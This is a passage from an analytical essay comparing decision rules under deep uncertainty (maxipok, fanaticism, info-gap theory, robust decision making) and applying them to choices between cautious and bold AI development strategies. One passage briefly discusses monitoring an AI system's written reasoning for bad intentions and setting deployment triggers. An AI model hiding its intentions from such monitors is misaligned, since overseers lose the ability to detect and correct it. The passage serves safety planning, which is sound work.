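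Maxipok can favour large gambles, even though it sounds protective, because it is a threshold rule. Suppose the default path has a 5% chance of an OK outcome and an all-in gamble has a 10% chance. Someone following maxipok would take the gamble. They would do so even if failure on the default path meant a permanent dictatorship with tolerable lives for billions of people and failure of the gamble meant extinction, because neither outcome is OK.

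Maxipok also ignores differences among acceptable outcomes. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine governments deciding whether to form a strong world government to stop terrorists from using advanced bioweapons. The world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would make civilization permanently 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and entrenching authoritarian control. If a good future without the world government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it, yet Maxipok favours forming it.

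The rule would be sound if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best achievable. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any decent civilization will eventually work out what is valuable and pursue it. They answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is valuable and not care. They also expect different groups to divide the resources of space, so the total value could fall anywhere between nothing and the best achievable, depending on how much each group gets.

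AI matters here because it could make middling futures permanent. MacAskill and Assadi argue that AI systems assigned to enforce a constitution could keep doing so, perhaps indefinitely, by copying themselves exactly, keeping backups and checking that their goals had not changed. A plan that improved the odds of survival by putting one developer in charge of the world could then be the wrong choice. No one can test claims about futures this distant, but the case against maxipok depends only on a fair chance that middling futures are possible and lasting.

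A more practical complaint comes from a reader's comment on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper by Forethought, the research organisation that published it. The reader points out that people do not know whether slowing AI development or pressing on with it reduces existential risk, so two people can both follow maxipok and campaign against each other.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Someone who maximizes expected value can count every degree of success, so the world government example is not a problem for them. But they must accept that a large enough prize can make up for a low probability, however small. *introduction to expected value fanaticism* gives the example of a potion that will almost certainly kill the drinker but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving them a happy life of a trillion years. The expected lifespan is about 1,000 years, so anyone maximizing expected years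 of happy life should drink it. Philosophers call this willingness to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one "fanaticism".

The problem extends beyond potions. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold the equivalent of 10<sup>52</sup> human lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save about 10<sup>30</sup> lives in expectation. By this arithmetic, almost any effect on existential risk outweighs almost anything else a person could do.

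Yet rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. Suppose someone is guaranteed a good outcome and can make it a thousand times better by accepting a 1% relative cut in the chance of getting it. That swap seems worth making, and so does the next. After 2,000 swaps, the chance is about one in 500 million. Beckstead and Thomas (2021) show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory of uncertain prospects must do one of three unattractive things. It must accept every swap, which they call reckless, refuse an enormous gain at some point to avoid a tiny extra risk, which they call timid, or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

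Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, adds that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events that they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. For example, if total value has a ceiling, a given number of additional happy lives adds less value the nearer the world already is to that ceiling, so how well life went for the ancient Egyptians could affect whether a gamble today is worthwhile. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the more plausible view. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examined this argument and a related one from Beckstead and Thomas. Wilkinson later defended a version of the Egypt argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* against objections from Russell and the philosopher Zachary Goodsell.

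Some positions lie in between. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney thinks sceptics should allow that neither the sure thing nor the long odds is required. *Exceeding Expectations* proposes replacing expected value with stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every possible level of value, and more likely to reach some level. All satisficers could accept a dominant option, whatever their thresholds, but in many pairs neither option dominates. Neither does in the bell-curve example, because the cautious strategy was more likely to reach low thresholds and the bet was more likely to reach high ones.

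The dispute over fanaticism has limited bearing on most bets in AI safety. People who refuse to let one-in-a-billion chances decide their choices can still fund a theory with a one-in-fifty chance, or take a gamble with a one-in-ten chance when the alternative is worse. The dispute matters more when the case for a bet depends entirely on the size of the prize. Satisficers can be fanatical too, because someone who cares only about the chance of reaching a threshold will give up all value below it to raise that chance by a billionth.

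### Pessimism about later centuries

People who think existential risk is very high often conclude that reducing it justifies almost any sacrifice. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high risk can weaken the case for reducing it, because high risk also shortens the future that survival would make possible.

His simplest model, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv* whatever the risk is, so reducing it from 20% to 10% is worth as much as reducing it from 2% to 1%. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth as much as one century. That is still a great deal,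 since it includes the lives of people alive today, but it is not astronomical.

The result changes if risk is high now and will soon fall, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. He calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries of human life:

| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
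|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for one weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person should spend heavily on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

This weakens the pessimist's case for gambles with large downsides. Suppose a bold plan would remove this century's 20% risk but leave later centuries just as dangerous. The plan would gain one century's worth of value, so it would be a mistake if it locked in bad institutions that destroyed more value than that. If the plan would also lower the risk in every later century to 0.1%, the future would be worth 1,000 centuries instead of four, a benefit of 996. A pessimist can therefore justify great sacrifices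 only by expecting risk to stay low afterward.

Thorstad considers three arguments for that optimism and finds none of them strong enough: that humanity will grow wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that settling other planets will protect people. But in a footnote he sets aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the danger, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. A commenter on Harris's summary of the paper objected that this argument is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. The omission matters here because those who favour bold AI plans often expect success with AI to reduce other risks.

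A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, complains that academic critics neglect uncertainty about which model is right. This uncertainty can matter a lot. Someone who thinks the plan has a 10% chance of ending the danger and a 90% chance of removing only this century's risk should value it at about 100 centuries, nearly all of which comes from the 10% chance. With a much smaller chance and a much larger future, the same reasoning would become fanatical. Thorstad's result is therefore strongest against pessimists who expect danger to continue whatever happens with AI.

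### One AI choice, two norms

Suppose a developer can either keep its AI systems within limits that people can check or gamble everything on superintelligence. "Limited success" means that people survive and stay in control but miss most of AI's potential benefits. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Value | Cautious strategy | All-in gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0 | 20% | 60% |
| Limited success | 40 | 70% | 5% |
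| Flourishing | 100 | 10% | 35% |

A satisficer who considers survival under human control good enough prefers the cautious strategy, which achieves it 80% of the time, compared with 40% for the gamble. A satisficer who will accept only flourishing prefers the gamble, which achieves it 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the cautious strategy. They can agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about whether the default path is failing.

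The cautious strategy has an expected value of 38 and the gamble 37, so maximizing expected value narrowly favors caution. If limited success were worth 30 instead of 40, the gamble would win by 36.5 to 31. The two strategies tie when limited success is worth about 38.5. Maximizing expected value involves no explicit threshold, but the choice still depends on how good a merely decent future is. People who measure the future in 10<sup>52</sup> lives may value limited success at close to 0. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people. They note that, by ordinary intuitions, someone who could have this future for certain should not accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for any better one. A person with those intuitions might value even limited success at 80 or 90.

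Uncertainty about the probabilities does not settle which strategy to choose. Suppose the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 5% to 35% on the cautious strategy and from 35% to 85% on the gamble, while the cautious strategy's chance of flourishing stays at 10% and the gamble's chance of limited success stays at 5%. A robust satisficer who requires at least a 50% chance of survival under human control accepts the cautious strategy across its whole range, but accepts the gamble only if its risk of catastrophe is 50% or less. A robust satisficer who instead requires at least a 20% chance of flourishing always rejects the cautious strategy, but accepts the gamble if its risk of catastrophe is 75% or less. The two reach opposite conclusions even though neither has to weigh one estimate against another, so the objection about hidden probabilities does not apply to them.

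Much therefore depends on who sets the standard. Mogensen and Thorstad found that the work on robust decision making gives no guidance about how small a regret has to be, and they presume that users choose for themselves. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that a business might aim for a return that compares favourably with its competitors'. By that standard, an AI developer that fell behind a rival would have failed, even if everyone survived. Most people exposed to the gamble have no stake in which company leads, but a catastrophe would kill them as well as the developer's staff. If the developer alone decides what counts as good enough, it can make its cautious path count as a failure by raising the standard, even if it has learned nothing new about the danger.

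## Info-gap theory: robustness against hoped-for windfalls

A robust satisficer wants the option that stays good enough across the widest range of errors, and so needs a way to measure that range. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion who co-wrote the paper that uses the college example, developed info-gap theory to measure it without probabilities. An info-gap is the difference between what people know and what they need to know to make a responsible decision. The theory began in engineering, and researchers have since applied it to conservation, economics and public policy.

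Info-gap theory has one measure for avoiding failure and another for reaching a windfall. The two can lead to opposite choices, so whether to take a high-variance bet can depend on which measure the decision-maker uses.

### Robustness and opportuneness

An info-gap analysis starts with a best estimate of whatever is uncertain, such as the load on a beam. The analyst then defines a family of growing sets of possible values around that estimate. The size of a set, *h*, is called the horizon of uncertainty. At *h* = 0 the set contains only the estimate, and as *h* grows it takes in values further away. There is no largest set, so the analyst never has to name a worst case. The analyst also needs a model of how the uncertain quantity affects each option's result, and a required outcome, below which the result counts as failure.

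Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, defines two functions from these parts. Let *R*(*q*, *u*) be the result of option *q* when the uncertain quantity turns out to be *u*, and let *U*(*h*) be the set of values at horizon *h*. For a required result *r*<sub>c</sub>, the robustness of option *q* is:

ĥ(*q*, *r*<sub>c</sub>) = the largest *h* at which *R*(*q*, *u*) ≥ *r*<sub>c</sub> for every *u* in *U*(*h*)

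In words, robustness is how wrong the best estimate can be before the option might miss its requirement. For a hoped-for windfall *r*<sub>w</sub>, well above the requirement, the opportuneness is:

β̂(*q*, *r*<sub>w</sub>) = the smallest *h* at which *R*(*q*, *u*) ≥ *r*<sub>w</sub> for at least one *u* in *U*(*h*)

Opportuneness is how wrong the best estimate must be before the option could deliver the windfall. A high figure is bad because the windfall is possible only if the estimate is badly wrong, whereas high robustness is good because it means the option tolerates large errors.

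For a simple, evenly loaded beam, robustness is the load the beam can carry minus the load the engineer expects. If the beam can carry 1,000 newtons per metre and the engineer expects 700, its robustness is 300 newtons per metre. The engineer can calculate this without estimating how likely an error of that size is.

### A worked example

Suppose a cautious safety programme has a best estimate of 50 on a 100-point scale, with an error scale of 5, and a bold one has a best estimate of 70, with an error scale of 20. The error scale is a rough size for a typical miss, based on past records or expert judgement. If the analyst measures errors in these units, robustness is:

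(estimate − requirement) / error scale

It is zero if the estimate is below the requirement.

| Required score | Cautious programme's robustness | Bold programme's robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 2 |
| 40 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 43.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 48 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.5 |

An actor who needs a score of 40 should choose the cautious programme, and one who needs 48 should choose the bold one. The two programmes are equally robust when the required score is 43.3, which matches the switch point in the bell-curve example only by coincidence. As with the startup rule, a higher requirement favours the bold option. But because the bold programme has the better estimate, the switch here comes while the cautious programme is still expected to succeed, with its estimate of 50 above 43.3.

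The ranking also depends heavily on the error scales. At a requirement of 40, the bold programme can fall 30 points short of its estimate and succeed, while the cautious one can fall only 10 points short. The cautious programme counts as more robust because 10 points is twice its error scale, while 30 points is only 1.5 times the bold programme's. If the bold programme's supporters put its error scale at 10 instead of 20, the switch point drops from 43.3 to 30. Error scales are hardest to judge for new methods, which have no track record.

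### When the goal is above both estimates

Now suppose the bold programme's estimate is only 45, with the same error scale of 20. It is then never more robust than the cautious programme, because its estimate exceeds any requirement it can meet by a smaller margin and its error scale is larger. A robust satisficer using the robustness formula will therefore never prefer a high-variance bet whose best estimate is lower than the cautious strategy's. Yet people usually have this kind of bet in mind when they say that a failing strategy justifies a gamble.

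If the actor needs a score of 60, both programmes have zero robustness, but their opportuneness differs. Opportuneness is the goal minus the estimate, divided by the error scale, which gives 2 for the cautious programme and 0.75 for the bold one. Lower is better, so this measure favours the bold programme, as it does for any goal above about 52.

If the results follow bell curves whose standard deviations match the error scales, the bold programme reaches 60 about 23% of the time, compared with 2% for the cautious programme. Robustness doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only how large the errors can get before success is no longer guaranteed. The probability of success also includes cases where the errors are favourable, so an option with zero robustness can still be quite likely to succeed.

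Opportuneness does account for favourable errors, but it shows only that a windfall is possible, and a plan can score better just because people know less about it. Suppose a third plan has an estimate of 20 and, because people know very little about it, an error scale of 80. Its opportuneness for a goal of 60 is 0.5, which is better than either programme's, mostly because its error scale is so large.

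Opportuneness also does not measure what happens if the bet goes badly. An actor could allow for this by first checking each programme's robustness against catastrophe. If a score below 20 would be catastrophic, that robustness is 6 for the cautious programme and 1.25 for the bold one. An actor who requires at least 3 would reject the bold programme however opportune it is. A long shot run alongside the cautious programme could pass the same test.

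### The innovation dilemma and the apple moth

Ben-Haim uses the term "innovation dilemma" for a choice between a promising but poorly understood option and a familiar one with a worse predicted result. The promising option need not involve new technology. Ben-Haim points out in *Managing innovation dilemmas* that people have to decide now, even though they will understand the innovation better later.

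*Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (Ben-Haim, 2016) resolves the dilemma by finding where the two options are equally robust, as in the first version of the worked example. One case is whether to polish a hole drilled in a metal plate. The edge of a hole concentrates stress, and lower concentrations are better. The predicted concentration is 2.0 for an unpolished hole and 2.9 for a polished one, because polishing pulls the hole slightly out of round. But drilling can leave small blemishes whose effects are hard to predict, and polishing removes them. The two options are equally robust at 3.3, so an engineer who can accept a higher concentration than that should polish the hole, even though the predicted result is worse.

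*Policy Dilemma of Innovation* (Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt, 2013) applies the method to the light brown apple moth, an Australian insect that reportedly feeds on more than 250 kinds of plant. After the moth turned up in Berkeley, California, in 2007, federal and state officials began a programme to eradicate it, which included aerial spraying. The US Department of Agriculture gave the programme about $90 million in emergency funding. Several University of California entomologists objected that the moth had been in the state for decades, could not be eradicated and was causing no crop damage.

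The study divides the experts into three camps. Optimists think the moth is harmless. Activists think a $90 million programme would limit annual losses to $0.55 billion. Pessimists expect losses of $1.1 billion whatever anyone does. The activists admit that the programme could backfire, for example by harming people's health, and end up costing more than the pessimists predict. As a precaution, the basic analysis sets the optimists aside and compares two options, in billions of dollars:

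| Option | Programme cost | Estimated loss | Error scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Intervene | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Doing nothing has the narrower range of results, though it is expected to cost about $0.46 billion more. Robustness is now the largest acceptable loss minus the estimated total loss, divided by the error scale. If officials can accept a loss of at most $1.1 billion, intervening has a robustness of 0.84 and doing nothing has none. (The paper gives 1 instead of 0.84, apparently because it leaves out the programme's cost.) The options are equally robust if the largest acceptable loss is about $1.4 billion. If it is $2 billion, doing nothing has a robustness of 4.5 and intervening has 2.5.

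Intervening is therefore the more robust option only where neither option is very robust. Ben-Haim and colleagues argue that if officials think the estimates could be wrong by several error scales, they cannot rely on either option to keep losses below $1.1 billion. They should then plan for a larger loss, and doing nothing becomes the better choice. The choice therefore depends on a judgement about how wrong the estimates might be, which the theory was meant to avoid.

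When no option reliably meets the requirement, Ben-Haim and colleagues suggest that officials may decide to accept a worse outcome, whereas under the startup rule they would gamble. Officials can do this with crop losses, because losing $2 billion is still much better than losing $5 billion. But an actor who thinks any result below the threshold means human extinction has no lower standard to accept.

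The study also considers two years of decisions, with losses in the second year counted at 70% of their value. Officials can intervene in both years, in either one, or in neither. Intervening in both is most robust if officials can accept losses of at most $2.3 billion, and intervening in neither is most robust if they can accept more. Intervening in only one year is never the best option.

In another version, officials weight the experts by how much they trust them. With 20% of the weight on the optimists and 40% on each of the other camps, the best choice still depends on the acceptable loss. With 70% on the optimists, doing nothing is the most robust choice whatever loss is acceptable, because intervening has a slightly higher expected cost (about $0.34 billion a year, compared with $0.33 billion) and that cost is less certain. Intervention is then like the bold programme with an estimate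 of 45, which could never be the more robust choice.

In reality, a state court suspended the aerial spraying in 2008, and officials later concluded that the moth had spread too far to eradicate. The study uses figures typical of the dispute to illustrate the method, so it is not evidence that the method would have led to a better decision.

### When greater robustness means a better chance

Ben-Haim's *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* proves three "proxy theorems" about when the more robust option is also more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities.

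This happens in one of his examples, where an animal has one unit of time left to forage before nightfall. It gathers food at a known rate of 1 where it is, and another site has an estimated rate of 1.1, with an error scale of 0.1. It can move after 0.1 or 0.4 of its time. Moving early is more robust if the animal needs more than 1 unit of food to survive the night, and moving late is more robust if it needs less.

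Suppose the animal needs 1.05. It survives an early move if the new site's rate is at least 1.056, and a late move if the rate is at least 1.083. Any rate good enough for the late move is also good enough for the early one, so moving early is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities are. The theorem for such cases requires that only one quantity is uncertain, that more of it always helps or always hurts, and that the animal's choice does not affect the uncertainty.

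The cautious and bold programmes do not meet that last condition, because their results have different spreads. Ben-Haim's other theorems cover such cases if the uncertainty sets are "coherent" with the true probabilities, which roughly means that both change in matching ways from one option to another. For example, the theorems apply if both programmes' results follow bell curves, the estimates are the true averages and the error scales are the true standard deviations. With the bold programme's estimate back at 70, the programme that is more robust for a given target is then also more likely to reach it. The cautious programme reaches 40 about 98% of the time and the bold one 93%, while the cautious programme reaches 48 about 66% of the time and the bold one 86%.

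Robustness and probability of success can rank the programmes differently if the error scales are wrong. Suppose the cautious programme's results have a standard deviation of 10, but everyone assumes 5 because its methods are familiar. The programme then reaches 40 only 84% of the time, so the bold programme is more likely to succeed even though the robustness calculation still favours the cautious one.

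It can also fail when several quantities are uncertain. Robustness measures the largest set around the estimate in which an option always succeeds. An option may also succeed in many cases outside that set, which raises its probability of success but not its robustness. Ben-Haim cites a doctoral thesis that found that only very strict conditions rule this out.

An actor that doesn't know the probabilities cannot easily check whether its sets are coherent with them. Ben-Haim answers that competition favors coherent sets, since animals and firms whose sets match reality survive more often. That may explain habits developed over many trials, but the first superintelligent system can be released only once. The theorems that cover options with different spreads also require both options to have positive robustness, so they do not apply when an actor's goal is above the estimated outcome of every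 option, which is when a gamble is most tempting.

### Evidence that increases uncertainty

True evidence can increase uncertainty by revealing a mistake, though people usually expect evidence to reduce it. *Evidence and uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2024) gives the example of fever in patients with acute leukaemia. Infection is the usual cause, so a doctor becomes less sure what is causing the fever when tests correctly show no infection.

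Ben-Haim argues that such surprises are valuable because they show where people's understanding is flawed. He therefore defines a special kind of opportuneness as the smallest error at which a result could be surprisingly bad, and so informative. He proves that a decision that is more robust than another at a given level of performance is also less opportune in this sense. Both measures depend on the worst possible result at each horizon of uncertainty.

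In Ben-Haim's example, an organisation divides a budget among five uses and needs a total benefit of at least 6. The basic budget has a robustness of about 0.5. Increasing it by 20% raises robustness to about 0.8, and cutting it by 20% reduces robustness to zero. The larger budget protects the organisation better, but it also makes the organisation less likely to learn from a disappointing result that its estimates were wrong. He suggests that an organisation could try the more informative allocation on a test case, where failure would presumably do less harm.

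The abstract describes a general conflict between robustness and opportuneness, but the proof covers only the special kind. Ordinary robustness and opportuneness can improve together, as the paper acknowledges. In the worked example, raising the cautious programme's estimate from 50 to 55 would increase its robustness at a requirement of 40 from 2 to 3 and improve its opportuneness for a goal of 60 from 2 to 1.

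Evidence that increases uncertainty can change which programme is best, but only if it affects one more than the other. Suppose a test shows that researchers understand the cautious programme less well than they thought, and they double its error scale to 10. Its robustness at a requirement of 40 falls from 2 to 1, which is below the bold programme's 1.5. But if they double both error scales, the cautious programme is still more robust, at 1 against 0.75.

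Surprising results in AI safety may often affect both cautious and bold plans. If a test showed that researchers had misunderstood how AI systems acquire goals, it would cast doubt on any bold plan based on the same understanding. Bad news about the cautious plan is therefore a weaker reason to gamble than it first appears.

### Robust only near the estimate

Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006. *The rise and rise of voodoo decision making* (Sniedovich, 2022) makes two main objections.

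Info-gap theory examines only the neighbourhood of the best estimate. Suppose an uncertain quantity could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the best estimate is 10. Option A is good enough from 0 to 20 and fails everywhere else. Option B is good enough everywhere except between 14 and 16. Robustness is the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure, so A has a robustness of 10 and B has a robustness of 4. Someone who trusts the estimate should choose A, but someone who thinks the true value could be anywhere should probably choose B.

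Sniedovich points out that engineers and mathematicians have used the same measure since the 1960s, under the name "radius of stability", to find how large a disturbance a system can withstand. They use it for small disturbances around a value they have reason to trust, but info-gap theory is meant for situations where the estimate may be badly wrong. Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* describes the result as garbage in, garbage out, since the estimate may be little better than a rumour.

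Ben-Haim's papers stress that the uncertainty sets have no upper limit and eventually include every possible value. This doesn't answer the objection, because the robustness calculation stops at the first failure and excludes everything beyond it. The proxy theorems are a better reply, since they show that robustness can be a good guide when the sets reflect the true probabilities. But they assume that the estimate and the sets contain real information, which is what Sniedovich disputes.

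The other objection is that info-gap theory is a version of maximin, the older rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Sniedovich proves this by treating the size of the tolerated error as the quantity to maximize and assuming the worst value within that error. Ben-Haim replies that maximin requires a judgement about how wrong the estimate could be, while info-gap theory requires a judgement about what result is necessary.

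Maximin and info-gap robustness can therefore lead to different choices. If errors in the first version of the worked example could be as large as two error scales, the worst results would be 40 for the cautious programme and 30 for the bold one, so maximin favours the cautious programme. An actor who needs 48 would still choose the bold one on robustness, because it can tolerate errors of up to 1.1 error scales, compared with 0.4 for the cautious one. Sniedovich is right about the mathematical form, and Ben-Haim is right that the choices can differ. Their dispute matters more for judging the theory's originality than its usefulness.

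The objection about poor estimates is much more serious for advanced AI. Suppose the required score is 40 and the bold programme has an estimate of 45 with an error scale of 20, which gives it a robustness of 0.25. One group of researchers estimates the cautious programme's score at 50 and another estimates it at 20, both with an error scale of 5. The cautious programme then has a robustness of 2 for the first group, which chooses it, and zero for the second, which chooses the bold programme.

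The groups' estimates are 30 points apart, six times the error scale they both use, so the scale is clearly too small. The case for caution was strong only because the scale didn't account for this disagreement. If the first group widened it to 30 to allow for the second group's view, the cautious programme's robustness would fall from 2 to 0.33, barely above the bold programme's.

The analysis can still narrow what the two groups need to settle. If they agree about the bold programme and go back to an error scale of 5, the cautious programme is more robust whenever its estimate is above about 41. They can then look for evidence about whether the estimate should be above or below 41, without agreeing on an exact figure. They can also repeat the calculation with several estimates and look for an option that does acceptably well with all of them.

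Info-gap theory is easier to justify for narrower questions, such as how far a monitoring system's detection rate could fall before the system became inadequate. A developer can measure that rate on current models and see how much it varies from test to test. But those measurements may not apply to a much more capable model, or to one that can recognize the tests.

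## Robust decision making and adaptive plans

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making. Analysts test each strategy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, covering the full range people consider plausible, to find the conditions under which it fails. Unlike info-gap theory, the method does not need a best estimate.

In the example that illustrated Sniedovich's objection, option A counted as more robust than option B because the calculation covered only values near the best estimate. Testing evenly spaced values across the whole range shows that A succeeds in about a fifth of them and B in nearly all.

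Robust decision making grew out of an argument at RAND about combat simulations. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined because they thought their models were useful for insight but not for prediction. In robust decision making, analysts likewise use a model that nobody trusts as a forecast to find out what a plan depends on.

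### A carbon tax, with or without subsidies

Robalino and Lempert (2000) used an early version of robust decision making to study climate policy. Economists broadly agree that any plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions should include a carbon tax, but they disagree about whether governments should also subsidise low-carbon technology. Subsidies may help if people are slow to adopt technologies they know little about, or if costs fall only after many people have adopted them, but nobody knows how strong these effects will be.

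An analysis begins with a list of strategies and a way to score them. Robalino and Lempert scored four strategies by their effect on world economic output over time: do nothing, tax carbon, subsidise technology, or do both. The tax would rise every year, but no faster than the estimated harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, and would return to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy would end permanently once the new technology reached a set market share, or if its share was still below a lower threshold after a set number of years.

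The next step is to generate possible futures. In Robalino and Lempert's computer model, many producers chose among energy sources with high, medium or low emissions, based on cost, experience and what they learned from other producers. The model had 30 uncertain inputs. Robalino and Lempert accepted only combinations of inputs that reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use, and used a search algorithm to find as varied a set as it could. They found 1,611 combinations, whose projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten.

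Robalino and Lempert then ran every strategy in every future and calculated its regret, or shortfall from the best strategy for that future.

If the best strategy in some future scores 100 and the tax alone scores 85, the tax alone has a regret of 15 in that future. Doing nothing and relying on subsidies alone did consistently worse than the other two strategies, so the remaining choice was between the tax alone and the tax with subsidies.

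To find out when each policy was better, they picked the five inputs most closely linked to emissions. Four described how easily new technology spreads, and the fifth was the damage from climate change. The tax alone was better when technology spread easily and climate change did little damage; otherwise, the combination was better. Later studies automate this step, known as scenario discovery, with algorithms that search the runs for a short description of the conditions in which a plan fails, such as "rainfall below one level and demand above another". A good description covers most of the futures in which the plan fails and few of those in which it succeeds.

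The size of the regrets mattered as much as their number. The combination was only slightly worse than the tax alone in futures that favoured the tax, but the tax alone could be much worse in futures that favoured the combination. Someone who thinks technology will probably spread smoothly can therefore still prefer the combination, because their regret would be smaller if that choice turned out to be wrong.

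The last step is to search for futures in which the strategy fails and redesign it if needed. Robalino and Lempert used an algorithm to look for a future that would overturn their conclusion, searching the inputs they had not examined. It ran for most of the time they were writing the paper and found none. In other studies, analysts find serious failures at this stage, so they change the strategies and run the analysis again.

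A search of this kind can find only the surprises that the model can produce. Counting futures also gives each one equal weight, which is the hidden probability that Mogensen and Thorstad object to. Robalino and Lempert partly avoided this problem by plotting which strategy performs best for every combination of two probabilities, one for obstacles to new technology and one for severe climate damage. Readers could find their own beliefs on the chart and see which strategy performed best under them.

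The subsidy is also structured like a sensible long shot. The government pays for something that may fail and, under a rule set in advance, stops paying if it does.

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) used both robust decision making and info-gap theory to choose a path for greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might have a threshold beyond which it changes abruptly, and when people might learn more about that threshold over time. The two methods gave similar but not identical recommendations. They differ in the order of their steps, how they treat gains and losses, and how they use rough information about probabilities. Their rough agreement is mildly reassuring, though a single problem cannot show how often they would agree.

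### Plans that change course

Some strategies fail in certain futures no matter how carefully analysts choose them, so analysts usually redesign them as plans that change as people learn. RAND developed one way to build such plans, assumption-based planning, to help the US Army adjust after the Cold War. Planners list the assumptions that would make a written plan fail if they were wrong, then identify those that might prove wrong during the plan's lifetime. They then look for actions that make an assumption less likely to fail, actions that limit the damage if it does, and warning signs to monitor.

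Suppose a developer's safety plan assumes that people can catch an AI system's bad intentions by reading its written reasoning. To protect that assumption, the developer could avoid training methods that make the reasoning less readable. To limit the damage if the assumption fails, it could pay for a second monitoring method that does not depend on the written reasoning. It could also plant misbehaviour in tests and record how often readers catch it. A rule such as "stop internal deployment if readers catch less than 90%" then sets a trigger, which is an observed value, fixed in advance, at which the plan changes.

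In an adaptive plan, planners start immediately on actions that are cheap, reversible or useful in nearly every future. They postpone expensive and irreversible actions until a predefined trigger occurs, and spend a little now to keep those actions possible. For example, the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* includes money to secure land for flood defences that nobody has yet decided to build.

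### The Colorado River Basin Study

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the American Southwest. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of water a year equally between four upstream states and three downstream ones, and a 1944 treaty gives Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot is the volume that covers an acre to a depth of one foot, or about 1,230 cubic metres.) In 2010 the seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, began studying whether the river could meet these commitments until 2060. The study, published in 2012, used robust decision making for its main analysis.

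Combining nearly 2,000 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules produced 23,508 futures. The flows came from historical records, tree rings and other evidence of the more distant past, and climate models. A simulation of the rivers and 12 reservoirs ran each future month by month. Two of the main tests were whether an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year reached the downstream states over ten years, and whether the surface of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, stayed above 1,000 feet.

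Existing management failed these tests in many futures. The downstream states were in trouble when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and also fell below an average of 13 million during an eight-year drought. Both conditions had occurred in the historical record. The upstream states were in trouble mainly in futures where climate change steadily reduced the flow, and those futures appeared only in the climate projections.

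The study then tested four packages of remedies, including conservation on farms and in cities, reuse of wastewater and desalination. One package contained every option, and another only those acceptable to most of the parties. The simulated managers monitored the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the other large reservoir, and the river's flow over the past five years. Whenever these fell below set values, they added the next most cost-effective option in the package. In futures with a declining river, the two most effective packages cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year.

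In a 2015 RAND dissertation, Bloom compared adaptive plans like these with two fixed ones. Changing nothing led to large regrets if the river dried up, and building everything immediately led to large regrets if it did not. The adaptive plans did reasonably well in both cases, but none was best in every scenario. Triggers that reacted sooner prevented more shortages but wasted more money.

Bloom also examined how fast a planner could learn which future was unfolding. In his example, the planner begins in 2012 by assigning a 50% probability to a decline in the river's flow, 25% to a severe decline and 25% to something milder. The flow stays near its historical average until 2020 and then falls for decades. By 2040 the planner has ruled out the milder futures but still cannot be sure that the decline is severe, even though it is. This uncertainty matters because a severe decline requires a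 much larger response. In Bloom's illustrative plan, the basin adds 2.1 million acre-feet a year of new supply or savings by 2030, but needs more than 3.6 million in the following decade if the decline is severe.

In some of the driest futures, none of the four packages was enough. Bloom estimated that once planners put the chance of a severe decline at about 30%, they would probably need measures outside the study, such as water markets, new pricing and new technology.

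### The river after 2026

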